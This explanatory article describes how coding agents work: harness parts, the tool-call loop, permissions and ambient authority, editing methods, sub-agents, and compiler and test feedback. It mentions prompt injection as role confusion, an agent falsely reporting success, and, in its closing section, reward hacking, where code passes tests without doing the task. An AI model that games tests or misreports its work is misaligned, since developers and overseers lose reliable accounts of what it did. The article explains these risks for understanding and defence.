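# Coding agents that run commands: how language models are connected to compilers, tests and APIs, and how their actions are kept safe

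## What a coding agent is and how it developed

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit a software project's files, run commands, compile code, run tests and call outside services. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing how an application reads dates, and the agent works through it in many small steps, most of which no person writes or reviews beforehand. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, a setting in which the model chooses and carries out several steps itself. Because the commands run on real machines, an agent's mistakes can delete files or expose passwords as well as produce bad code.

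### The model and the harness

A language model is trained on very large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it is given. Source code is text, so models can write it too. But a model cannot open a file or start a program on its own. It can also process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which must hold the developer's request, the relevant files and the results of earlier steps. Most large projects contain far more text than fits, so another program has to select what to include.

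The other tools a coding agent uses are older than language models. A shell is a program that interprets typed commands and starts other programs; one line can list a folder, erase it or copy it to another computer. A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run and reports an error where the code breaks the language's rules. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of a project and compare the results with the expected ones. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a piece of software accepts from other software, such as a request to a payment service to refund a customer.

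The harness connects the model to compilers, tests and APIs. It is everything in a coding agent except the model: the loop that calls the model repeatedly, the tools, the handling of the context window, the permission checks and the extensions. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to carry out a named action with given arguments. The harness performs the action and returns the result to the model as text.

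Engineers summarize this as "agent = model + harness", a formula that became popular in early 2026. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) defines the harness as the software around a language model that lets it work on a repository, which is a project's files and their history. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) used that definition in *Harness Engineering* and read the source code of eleven harnesses. They found the same seven parts in each, though in some cases a part amounted to almost nothing. The table lists these parts and the form each takes in Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines of code.

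| Part | What it does | Form in Mini-SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates the model's output with the execution of actions; decides when to stop | A plain loop |
| Model connection | Assembles the text for the model and sends it to the provider | One library call and one template |
| Tools | Define and execute what the agent can do | A shell, nothing else |
| Memory and context | Ration the context window; keep knowledge between sessions | The whole history, never shortened |
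| Safety and permissions | Decide what runs, what needs a person's consent and what is forbidden | Limits on cost and number of steps |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates further agents | None |
| Extensions | Let users add capabilities | Python interfaces that a programmer can reimplement |

Mini-SWE-Agent's reported results on a standard test of coding ability are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although the figures come from different models and dates. It is listed with no check on what a command does, so a high score is no evidence that an agent is safe to run. The harness still affects performance. Barbaste and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who let software improve a harness automatically, starting from only a shell. The resulting harness solved 71.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The gains came from changes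 to tools, long-term memory and the code between model and tools, while changes to the model's standing instructions contributed little by themselves.

Two related terms are easily confused with "harness". A framework, such as LangChain, is a library that a programmer imports to build an agent, whereas a harness is a finished program that a developer works in. None of the eleven harnesses uses a general-purpose framework at its core, but the distinction is becoming less clear, since LangChain's maker now also ships a harness and several harnesses can also be used as libraries. A benchmark harness (or evaluation harness) is a testing program that runs a complete agent on a series of tasks and records the scores. From here on, "harness" on its own means the part of the agent.

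### From completion to agents, 2021 to 2025

The first widely used product of this kind, GitHub Copilot, only completed code. GitHub announced it in June 2021 as an addition to code editors that suggested the next lines as the developer typed. It ran on OpenAI Codex, a version of the language model GPT-3 further trained on public source code, including 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million repositories. (OpenAI reused the name Codex in 2025 for its separate coding agent.) GitHub reported that Copilot, given the first line of certain Python functions, completed them correctly 43% of the time on the first attempt and 57% of the time within ten attempts. Copilot was useful despite these errors because programmers read each suggestion before keeping it.

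Meanwhile, researchers were connecting models to tools. ReAct (Yao and colleagues, 2022) had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, such as looking something up in Wikipedia, and added the result of each action to the text before the next step. Most current agents are based on that loop. Toolformer (Schick and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model could be trained to decide when to call a calculator or a search engine. In March 2023 OpenAI brought the idea to the general public with ChatGPT plugins, which let the model call other companies' services. One of OpenAI's own plugins ran Python code written by the model in an isolated environment.

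In October 2023, Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench, a harder test of software engineering than completing single functions. It gives a system a real repository and a real problem report from GitHub, then runs the project's tests to see whether the system's changes solve the problem. The best model in the original paper solved about 2%. In 2024 some of the same researchers built SWE-agent, which replaced the commands people use for viewing and editing files with ones designed for the model, and it solved 12.5%. SWE-agent also used a newer model, so the improvement was not due to the harness alone. Some researchers questioned whether a free-running loop was necessary. Their system, Agentless, followed a fixed sequence (find the fault, repair it, check the repair) and was competitive with the agents of its day on a smaller version of the test.

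Commercial products adopted the loop within a few months of each other in 2025. On 6 February, GitHub announced an agent mode for Copilot that ran commands on the user's own computer. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Code, which runs in a terminal (the window in which a developer types shell commands), and in April OpenAI released a similar program, Codex CLI. In May, both OpenAI and GitHub added agents that work on a rented machine in the cloud and return a proposed change for review. OpenAI said tasks usually took between 1 and 30 minutes.

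### Late 2026: use and length of task

Coding agents are now widely used. Codex passed two million weekly users in mid-March 2026, five times its use at the start of the year. People with direct knowledge told WIRED that its use was about 5% of Claude Code's in September 2025 and roughly 40% in January 2026. Codex and Claude Code compete with Cursor, Google's Gemini CLI, Amazon's Kiro and open-source harnesses such as OpenHands and OpenCode. Most of the harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined accept extensions in common formats, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting outside tools.

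The best-known measure of what the agents can do is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals to carry out software tasks and takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. It then runs an agent on the same tasks, several times each, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length t:

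P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

The constants a and b differ from agent to agent. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through one half, t = e^(a/b). GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works unattended, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR also picks a suitable harness for each model, sometimes Claude Code or Codex, so the horizon measures the model and harness together.

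In March 2025 the best model's time horizon, measured by how long tasks take a person, was around 50 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update added much longer tasks, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the old and new figures are not directly comparable.

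The trend is more certain than any single estimate. Opus 4.6's twelve-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the older set contained few tasks long enough to test it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal multiples of task length also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

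A larger doubt is how closely the tasks resemble daily work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human times are those of people new to the project. Faisal also reports that the author Ramez Naam estimated the horizon on real assignments from internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, Naam put it at about nine minutes for Google and sixteen for OpenAI, while extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. This is one analyst's estimate, reported secondhand, though OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original ones. A developer in late 2026 can therefore hand over a job that involves too many commands to read one by one, but must still expect failures on ordinary work.

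### Whose authority a command carries

When Copilot only completed code, a wrong suggestion did nothing until a person accepted it and ran the program. An agent runs commands itself, and the developer may read about them afterwards or not at all. A reviewer can correct bad code in a file, but editing text won't restore a deleted database or make a published password secret again. Even running the tests, which sounds harmless, executes whatever code the project contains.

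What a command can do depends on the account it runs under. Operating systems such as Windows, macOS and Linux attach each running program, or process, to a user account, and a process normally passes that account's rights to every process it starts. If a developer opens a harness in a terminal, and the harness starts a shell that starts a test program, all three can normally do whatever the developer can. Security engineers use the term ambient authority for the power a program has because of the user account it runs under, regardless of its task. The operating system checks whether the account may delete a file, but not whether the deletion is relevant to the task, such as repairing a date function.

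A developer's account usually reaches a long way:

- **Source code.** The account can read and change every project on the machine, and often many more on the company's server.
- **Credentials.** Passwords, access tokens and cryptographic keys commonly sit in configuration files, where the developer's programs can use them without asking again.
- **Cloud services.** Once a developer has logged in with a provider's command-line program, later commands can start machines, read stored data or delete it, and run up charges.
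- **Production systems.** These are the systems that customers use. Some developers can connect to the live database directly. Others can reach production through the code itself, because many companies install an accepted change automatically.

The date repair needs only one folder, a compiler and a test suite. The principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, holds that a program should have only the rights its job requires. This principle is awkward to apply to coding agents because nobody knows in advance which files and services a task will need. If the harness grants too little access, the agent gets stuck, but access to the whole account includes the payroll database as well as the date function.

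OpenAI's cloud version of Codex was comparatively restricted when it launched in 2025. Each task ran in its own environment, with the user's repository already loaded and no general internet access, though OpenAI later made internet access an option. But even a restricted environment may need a credential to fetch the code. In March 2026, SecurityWeek reported a flaw, already fixed, in the step that prepared Codex's tasks. That step could treat text from a repository as a command, which could have let an attacker steal the user's GitHub access tokens.

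## How a model's output becomes an executed command

The harness turns a model's text into actions by repeating one cycle. It sends the model the task and a list of available tools, reads the reply, carries out any tool call in it and sends back the result. The cycle ends when the model replies without a tool call or the agent reaches a limit.

### One cycle of the loop

In outline, the loop is short:

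```
messages = [system prompt, user request]
repeat:
    if a limit on steps, cost or time is reached: stop
    reply = model(messages, tool definitions)
    add reply to messages
    if reply contains no tool call: show it to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        if the call is invalid:          result = error message
        else if permission is refused:   result = refusal
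        else:                            result = output of the tool
        add result to messages
```

The system prompt contains the harness maker's standing instructions to the model. Its length varies widely. Pi, a deliberately small open-source harness, generates 30 to 40 lines, while OpenHands assembles 18 named sections. Most harnesses add notes, for example on how to run the tests, that the project's developers keep in a file such as AGENTS.md. The user's request comes next.

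The first call to the model usually includes little of the project's code. The model requests files as it needs them and finds them mainly through ordinary text search. Many other language model applications search by similarity of meaning, but Barbaste and colleagues found no harness that does this for source code. They suggest that exact names and file paths already make code easy to search, and that an index of meanings would go out of date with every edit.

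With the messages, the harness sends a definition of each tool. The exact format differs between model providers, but a simplified definition of a file-editing tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "replace_text",
  "description": "Replace a passage in a file. The old text must occur exactly once.",
  "parameters": {
    "path": "string",
    "old_text": "string",
    "new_text": "string"
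  }
}
```

To use the tool, the model writes a tool call that fits the definition:

```json
{
  "id": "call_3",
  "name": "replace_text",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "dates.py",
    "old_text": "%m/%d/%Y",
    "new_text": "%d/%m/%Y"
  }
}
```

The model generates this call in the same way as any other text, so the call can contain mistakes. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form. Some harnesses also correct small errors. For example, Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, converts the text "42" into a number where a tool expects one. Pi rejects every tool call in a reply that was cut off at the length limit, because incomplete arguments can still pass the check.

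A valid call then goes through the permission checks, which allow it, refuse it or ask the user. If the call passes, the harness runs it. The harness usually edits files with its own code, and it runs shell commands in a shell that it starts under the user's account. It adds the output to the messages with the call's identifier, so that the model can match results to requests. It also adds errors and refusals, which lets the model try something else.

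One reply can contain several tool calls. Claude Code runs them at the same time only if their tools are marked as safe to run in parallel, such as those for file reads and searches. It runs edits and shell commands one after another.

Most harnesses stop when a reply contains no tool call, but they differ in what else can end the loop. Gemini CLI stops after 100 turns by default and Hermes after 90, while Pi has no cap. To catch an agent stuck repeating itself, Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls, and OpenCode asks the user what to do after three. Barbaste and colleagues found no automatic check for repetition in Claude Code or Codex.

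### A worked example: repairing a date function

Suppose an application should read dates with the day first, but its function `parse_date` expects the month first:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%m/%d/%Y").date()
```

One test gives the function "31/12/2026" and fails, since there is no month 31. The system prompt tells the model to act as a coding agent and use the tools provided, and a project note adds that `pytest` runs the tests. The user writes: "test_day_first fails. Please fix parse_date." The harness offers three tools, for running a shell command, reading a file and replacing text. The repair then takes five calls to the model:

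| Call | What the model returns | What the harness adds to the messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `shell`: `pytest test_dates.py` | "1 failed. ValueError: time data '31/12/2026' does not match format '%m/%d/%Y'" |
| 2 | `read_file`: `dates.py` | The text of the file, including the function above |
| 3 | `replace_text`: in `dates.py`, `%m/%d/%Y` becomes `%d/%m/%Y` | "1 replacement made" |
| 4 | `shell`: `pytest test_dates.py` | "1 passed" |
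| 5 | "parse_date now reads the day first, and the test passes." | Nothing; the loop ends |

The user wrote two short sentences, and the agent ran two shell commands and changed a file. The fifth reply is the model's account of its work. The harness in this example doesn't check that account against the test output, so a false report of success would also end the loop.

### Roles are labels, not barriers

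Each message has a role, such as "system", "user" or "tool". The software that runs the model joins the messages into a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in which the model processes text. It inserts reserved markers to show where each message begins and ends and which role it has. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these markers as structural delimiters that a model learns to parse. The markers differ between model families, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents.

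Developers train models to give system instructions priority over the user's and to treat tool results as information, not as instructions. This training produces a learned tendency, which can fail. No fixed check stops text in a tool result from influencing the model's next tool call, whereas an operating system applies the same file permission check however a request is worded. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models do not reliably track the labels that mark the source of each piece of text and infer who is speaking partly from its style, a weakness that makes prompt injection possible.

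Rules in the system prompt have the same limitation. Mistral Vibe's prompt ranks seven sources of instructions and puts outside data last, but the ranking is only text, and the model may fail to follow it. According to OpenCode's description of its editing tool, an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues looked for code that enforces this and found none. A harness can guarantee such a rule only by checking the tool call in its own code.

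### Why long tasks use so many tokens

The model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so each call includes the whole conversation so far. If the first call sends s tokens and every cycle adds t more, call number k sends s + t(k − 1). The total over n calls is:

ns + tn(n − 1)/2

With s = 10,000 and t = 2,000, the five calls of the date repair send 70,000 tokens. A task with 20 calls sends 580,000, and one with 40 calls sends 1,960,000, more than three times as many for twice the number of calls. Providers generally charge by the token, so this growth makes long tasks more expensive as well as slower.

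Most of those tokens are repeats. The last of the 20 calls sends 48,000 tokens, which is the whole conversation up to that point, so the other 532,000 tokens (about 92% of the total) are text the provider has processed before. With caching, the provider stores its intermediate results for the beginning of a text and reuses them when a later request begins in exactly the same way. If something near the beginning changes, the provider must reprocess everything after it. Harnesses therefore put the stable text first. Claude Code places its fixed instructions before anything specific to the session, and Hermes gives the date in its prompt but not the time, which would keep changing.

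Caching reduces the computation needed to process repeated text, but the text still takes up space in the context window. When the window is nearly full, most harnesses have a model summarize the older messages and continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. If the harness in the 20-call example replaced the first ten cycles with a 2,000-token summary, the total would fall from 580,000 to about 430,000, including the call that writes the summary.

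Seven of the eleven harnesses in Barbaste and colleagues' study start compaction when the conversation reaches a set size. Claude Code waits until the context window is almost full, while Gemini CLI starts at half the model's limit and keeps the latest 30% of the conversation word for word. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that reads the token count the provider returns with each reply, so it does not have to count tokens itself.

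A summary can leave out a detail the agent needs later. *Beyond the Model* (2026), which tested harness components separately, warns that aggressive compression may remove information still useful for coding and debugging. Mistral Vibe reduces this risk by copying the user's earlier messages into the shortened conversation, which preserves the original request. Hermes keeps the full history in a searchable database.

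### One shell tool or 43 typed tools

Barbaste and colleagues based their comparison on about four million lines of source code. They examined the July 2026 versions of the harnesses and compared eight of them with their April versions. They described how each design works but didn't run the harnesses on a shared set of tasks, so the study cannot show which works best. The evidence on Claude Code is the weakest, because it comes from a copy of the source that circulated in March 2026 rather than an official release. Details such as the number of tools also change within weeks.

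Because Mini-SWE-Agent's only tool is a shell, the model searches, reads and edits files by writing commands. Each command runs in a new shell, so moving to another folder in one command has no effect on the next.

Claude Code has 43 typed tools, whose definitions specify what arguments they accept. Each tool also has its own code for checking those arguments, asking for permission and displaying the action to the user. Among other harnesses, Pi includes seven tools and offers four by default, while Hermes has 69.

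The main advantage of a typed tool is that the harness knows in advance what kind of action a call will perform. A call to `read_file` reads a file, but a single shell command can read a file, delete it and send a copy to another computer, so the harness has to analyze the command to determine what it will do. Typed tools are also easier for people to follow, which is one reason Claude Code's system prompt tells the model to use them instead of the shell where possible.

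Claude Code also includes a shell tool, so its typed tools alone do not limit what the agent can do. The definitions of typed tools also take up space in the context window, and Claude Code leaves out many of them until the model searches for them. Barbaste and colleagues recommend starting with a shell and adding tools only when the agent fails without them.

### How agents edit files

Most harnesses let a model edit a file by specifying just the change, because writing out the whole file again wastes tokens when only one line is wrong. The harness must then find the right place in the file, which is difficult if the model misquotes the existing text.

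| Method | How the model specifies a change | Typical failure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replacement | Gives the old text and the new text | The old text is misquoted or occurs more than once | Claude Code, Mistral Vibe |
| Patch | Lists lines to remove and add, with nearby lines to mark the place | The nearby lines do not match the file | Codex, OpenCode with GPT models |
| Fuzzy matching | Gives old and new text; the harness accepts a close match | The harness changes the wrong passage | Hermes, Gemini CLI, OpenCode with most other models |
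| Shell command | Writes a text-processing command | The pattern matches too much or too little | Mini-SWE-Agent |

For the date repair, a patch would contain the old line marked with a minus sign and the new one marked with a plus sign:

```diff
-    return datetime.strptime(text, "%m/%d/%Y").date()
+    return datetime.strptime(text, "%d/%m/%Y").date()
```

Exact replacement would work too, because `%m/%d/%Y` occurs only once in the file. If a second function used the same format, the tool would return an error and the model would have to quote a longer passage. The extra call uses more tokens, but the harness makes an edit only when the quoted text matches exactly one passage.

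Fuzzy matching avoids some of these failed calls. Hermes tries nine strategies in turn, starting with an exact match and allowing progressively larger differences. OpenCode also has nine stages, one of which accepts a similarity of 0.65 on a measure that counts single-character changes, where 1 means identical. On such a measure, the wrong date format and the right one have a similarity of 0.75, so a close match can still be different code. Gemini CLI also tries looser matches, and if they all fail, it asks a model to correct the requested edit.

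The best method may depend on the model. Aider, one of the earliest open-source coding agents, supports 13 editing formats and selects one to suit the model. Barbaste and colleagues recommend exact replacement for the strongest models and more tolerant matching for weaker ones. They note that Mistral Vibe switched to exact replacement between April and July 2026. Their advice is plausible, but it is based on developers' choices rather than a measured comparison of error rates.

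### Sub-agents

A sub-agent is a further run of the loop that an agent starts for part of its task. The main agent might ask one to find every place where an application reads dates. The sub-agent has its own list of messages, opens dozens of files and returns a short answer. The main agent's context window then holds the answer but not the contents of all those files. Nine of the eleven harnesses support sub-agents, including Pi, which leaves them to an optional extension. Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent do not. The main designs differ in three ways:

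- **What a sub-agent knows.** In Codex, it can inherit the full conversation or only the last few turns. In Hermes, it starts with a fresh conversation and a stated goal.
- **How many can run.** Mistral Vibe waits for each sub-agent to finish. Claude Code can run several at once, and they can start sub-agents of their own.
- **What a sub-agent may do.** Hermes gives it no tool that the main agent lacks. In Claude Code, a sub-agent working in the background cannot show the user an approval prompt, so the harness refuses any action that would need one.

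Sub-agents can save time on searches that divide easily into parts, but they use extra tokens. Barbaste and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of its multi-agent research system, which used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Anthropic also cautioned that most coding tasks offer fewer opportunities for parallel work than research does. Although each sub-agent has a separate conversation, its commands run under the same user account as the main agent's, with the same security limits, unless the harness adds restrictions.

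### Which parts of a harness improve results

The most detailed evidence on individual components comes from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that automatically improved a shell-only harness. The model, GPT-5.4, stayed the same throughout. In each round, the system ran the harness on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. One agent analyzed the failures, and another edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. The system checked these predictions in the next round and reversed edits that had not helped.

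After ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the share of tasks solved had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9%. The researchers then added each type of change to the original harness separately:

| Harness | Tasks solved | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with only a shell | 69.7% | – |
| Long-term memory added | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| New tools added | 73.0% | +3.3 |
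| Middleware added | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| New system prompt added | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four added | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The memory held 12 lessons from earlier attempts. The main new tool was an expanded shell that also showed the model relevant hints from nearby files. The middleware, which is code that runs between steps of the loop, forced a final check before the agent finished. The new system prompt added 79 lines of general working rules, which did not help without the other changes.

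The three helpful changes added a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but only 7.3 when combined with the new prompt. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overlap, because several components made the agent recheck its work, which used up time on long tasks. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent solved 63.3% with memory alone and 53.3% with the complete harness.

These differences are small. With 89 tasks, one task is worth about 1.1 points, so the loss from the system prompt is about two tasks. The researchers also ran the improvement process only once and chose the best version by its score on the same tasks. Results on another benchmark or with other models are a fairer test. On SWE-bench Verified, the new harness solved 75.6% of 500 tasks, against 75.2% for the original, and used 12% fewer tokens. (Barbaste and colleagues give the SWE-bench figure as 71.9%, which is Codex's score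 on Terminal-Bench 2.) With three models from other companies, the new harness gained between 5.1 and 10.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.

*Beyond the Model* supports part of this result. It tested components on ProgramBench, where agents have to create whole repositories, and found that a set of structured tools and specialized sub-agents helped most consistently. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the tools added 3.54 points and the sub-agents added 4.46. Planning and skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads when needed, had smaller effects that varied with the model.

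Other results suggest that the choice between finished harnesses matters less. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode, and also repeated runs unchanged. No harness was consistently best, and switching harness changed about as many task outcomes as running the same one again. Some model-harness pairs were exceptions: OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead with another. The cost per task differed between harnesses by less than 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for others.

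*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for machine-learning engineering. Giving the model a coding-agent environment improved results more than any other change tested, and adding more components after that produced no statistically significant gain. A model therefore seems to benefit most from being able to act on a project at all, while the value of further components depends on the model and the task.

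## How compilers and tests guide the agent

In the date repair, a failed test showed the model what was wrong, and the same test passed once the edit was right. Compilers, tests and similar checkers suit coding agents well because they return text, usually within seconds or minutes, and their results do not depend on how confidently the model describes its own work. Researchers call their output execution feedback, although some checkers examine code without running it.

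### What each checker reports

| Checker | What it examines | A mistake around `parse_date` that it would catch | Does it run the project's code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Whether the text follows the language's grammar | A missing closing bracket | No |
| Linter | Patterns that usually indicate a mistake | A misspelled name, such as `datetme` | Usually not |
| Type checker | Whether each operation receives the kind of value it expects | Another function passes in a number instead of text | Usually not |
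| Compiler | Whether the program translates into machine code; in many languages this includes types | In a compiled language, a call to a function that does not exist | Often, through build scripts |
| Language server | The project during editing; it supplies an editor with errors and their locations | Any of the above, with file and line | Sometimes |
| Unit test | What the program does on chosen inputs | "31/12/2026" produces an error | Yes |
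| Proof checker | Whether a written proof establishes a stated property for every permitted input | A false proof that the function never fails | Usually not |

Most of these checkers would miss the mistake in the date repair. The format `%m/%d/%Y` is valid Python and has the right type, so a parser, a linter and a type checker would all accept it. The test exposed the mistake only because there is no month 31. Given "03/04/2026", the faulty function returns 4 March without an error, so a test on that date would have to compare the result with 3 April to catch the mistake.

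In the simplest arrangement, the model runs checks through the shell, but it may not run them when it should. Some harnesses therefore run checks automatically. After an edit to a Python file, Aider by default parses the file to find broken syntax, compiles it with Python's built-in compile function without running it, and runs the linter Flake8 to find a short list of serious faults, such as undefined names, ignoring style. Aider shows the user any errors and offers to have the model repair them. If the user agrees, the model receives the error messages with the nearby lines of code. Aider limits these corrections to three rounds per request. It can also run a test command that the user supplies.

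OpenCode uses a language server instead. Barbaste and colleagues found that it appends the server's diagnostics to the result of an edit. The message that confirms the edit can therefore also report an undefined name, which saves a call to the model. Gemini CLI adds diagnostics from the developer's editor during the conversation.

Tests take longer, and a large project may have too many to run after every edit. The model usually chooses which tests to run and then reports the outcome, so it can leave out a relevant test or misreport a failure. One version of Claude Code's system prompt tells the model not to claim that all tests pass when the output shows failures, and not to weaken a failing check to get a passing result. Anthropic includes that passage for internal users first. Of the eleven harnesses Barbaste and colleagues studied, only Hermes backs such an instruction with code, using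 a guard that runs when the model tries to finish.

Checking a project can also run its code. The test program pytest loads the project's files to find tests, and many build systems run the project's scripts before or during compilation. An agent that only compiles an unfamiliar repository may therefore run the repository's code with the developer's access rights, which is one reason to confine builds and tests to a sandbox. Aider's three checks avoid this problem because they only read or translate the file.

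### Feedback during a task and feedback in training

A test result can help a model in two ways. During a task, it is text in the context window that influences the next tool call but has no effect after the conversation ends. During training, it becomes a reward, a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's parameters, which affects every later task.

In an early study of self-debugging, *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023), Chen, Lin and colleagues showed a model a few worked examples of debugging, then had it explain its own code, read any test results and try again. Accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points on tasks with unit tests. On a database-query task without tests, where the model relied on its own explanation, it rose by 2 to 3 points.

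Gehring and colleagues at Meta combined both kinds in *RLEF* (2024), short for reinforcement learning from execution feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the behavior that earned higher rewards more likely. The model had up to three tries at writing a program for each competition problem. Between tries it saw the results of public tests, but the reward also depended on hidden tests of the final program. Training raised the share of test problems solved by the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, from 27.5% to 40.1%.

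In 2025, researchers extended this approach from single programs to whole repositories. DeepSWE, from the Agentica project and Together AI, trained the open model Qwen3-32B as an agent that edited files and ran commands. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. After about 200 training steps, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by roughly 20 points to 42.2%.

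A single reward at the end gives little information about a long task. If an agent runs twenty commands and the tests fail, the reward does not indicate which command was the mistake. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, addressed this problem for agents that work through a shell. Their method starts by comparing several attempts at the same task. If attempt n earns a total reward of R_n, its advantage is

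A_n = (R_n − median) / (MAD + ε)

where MAD is the median distance of the rewards from their median, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four attempts earn 3, 2, 1 and 0. The median is 1.5 and the MAD is 1, so the advantages are about +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Training makes the commands in the first two attempts more likely and those in the others less likely.

This still treats every command in an attempt alike. Su and Wen therefore parse each shell command and group those with a similar structure, ignoring details such as file names. If attempts that searched a file at the second step usually did better than attempts that edited it immediately, the search receives extra credit. A third term compares attempts that followed similar paths up to that point.

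Su and Wen trained Qwen3-14B on tasks of up to six steps and scored it by comparing its printed answers and the files it changed with references. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the model before this training, after training with GSPO (an existing method that treats each attempt as a whole) and after training with Su and Wen's method.

| Task | Untrained | GSPO | Su and Wen |
|---|---|---|---|
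| ShellOps, finding an answer | 26.0 | 25.5 | 46.5 |
| ShellOps, editing files | 7.1 | 10.9 | 26.5 |
| DataBench, questions about tables | 63.7 | 70.1 | 74.1 |
| AgentBench, operating-system tasks | 57.9 | 61.4 | 58.6 |

The largest gains are on ShellOps, a set of tasks that Su and Wen built themselves. GSPO did better on the operating-system tasks. The experiment supports giving credit to individual commands, but only for a small model on short tasks.

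### How much checking improves the odds

Even without training, a model that can check its work can simply try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that the attempts are independent, and that perfect tests accept every right solution and reject every wrong one. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.3 probability of being correct, the probability that at least one of five is correct is 0.83. Tests let the agent identify a correct solution when one appears, although the model is no better at any single attempt.

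Real tests are less reliable. Suppose they still accept every right solution but also accept a wrong one with probability f. An attempt is right and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. An accepted solution is therefore right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, this is 0.81, so almost one accepted solution in five is wrong. The result depends heavily on the difficulty of the task as well as on the tests:

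| Chance that tests accept a wrong solution (f) | Accepted solution is right if p = 0.3 | Accepted solution is right if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 15% |

A test suite that works well for routine repairs can thus be unreliable on a task the model rarely solves, and more attempts do not correct this. If an agent with p = 0.3 and f = 0.1 makes up to five attempts and stops at the first one the tests accept, it delivers a right solution 73% of the time and a wrong one 17% of the time. In the remaining 10% of cases, no attempt passes.

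The assumption that attempts are independent is also optimistic, because a model that misunderstands a task once will often misunderstand it again. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and always failed another third. If it solved the remaining tasks half the time, its average success rate would be 50%, and the formula would predict 97% after five attempts. But the true figure could not be much above two thirds, because repeated attempts had not helped with the tasks it always failed.

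An agent that reads the results of a failed test is not making independent attempts either. The error message can make the next attempt more likely to be right. It can also help the model fit its code to the particular tests, which raises f.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

A model can write code that passes the tests without doing the task, which researchers call test gaming or reward hacking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines cheating on evaluations broadly. It counts solutions that violate the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule, because the evaluation may then not measure what it was meant to.

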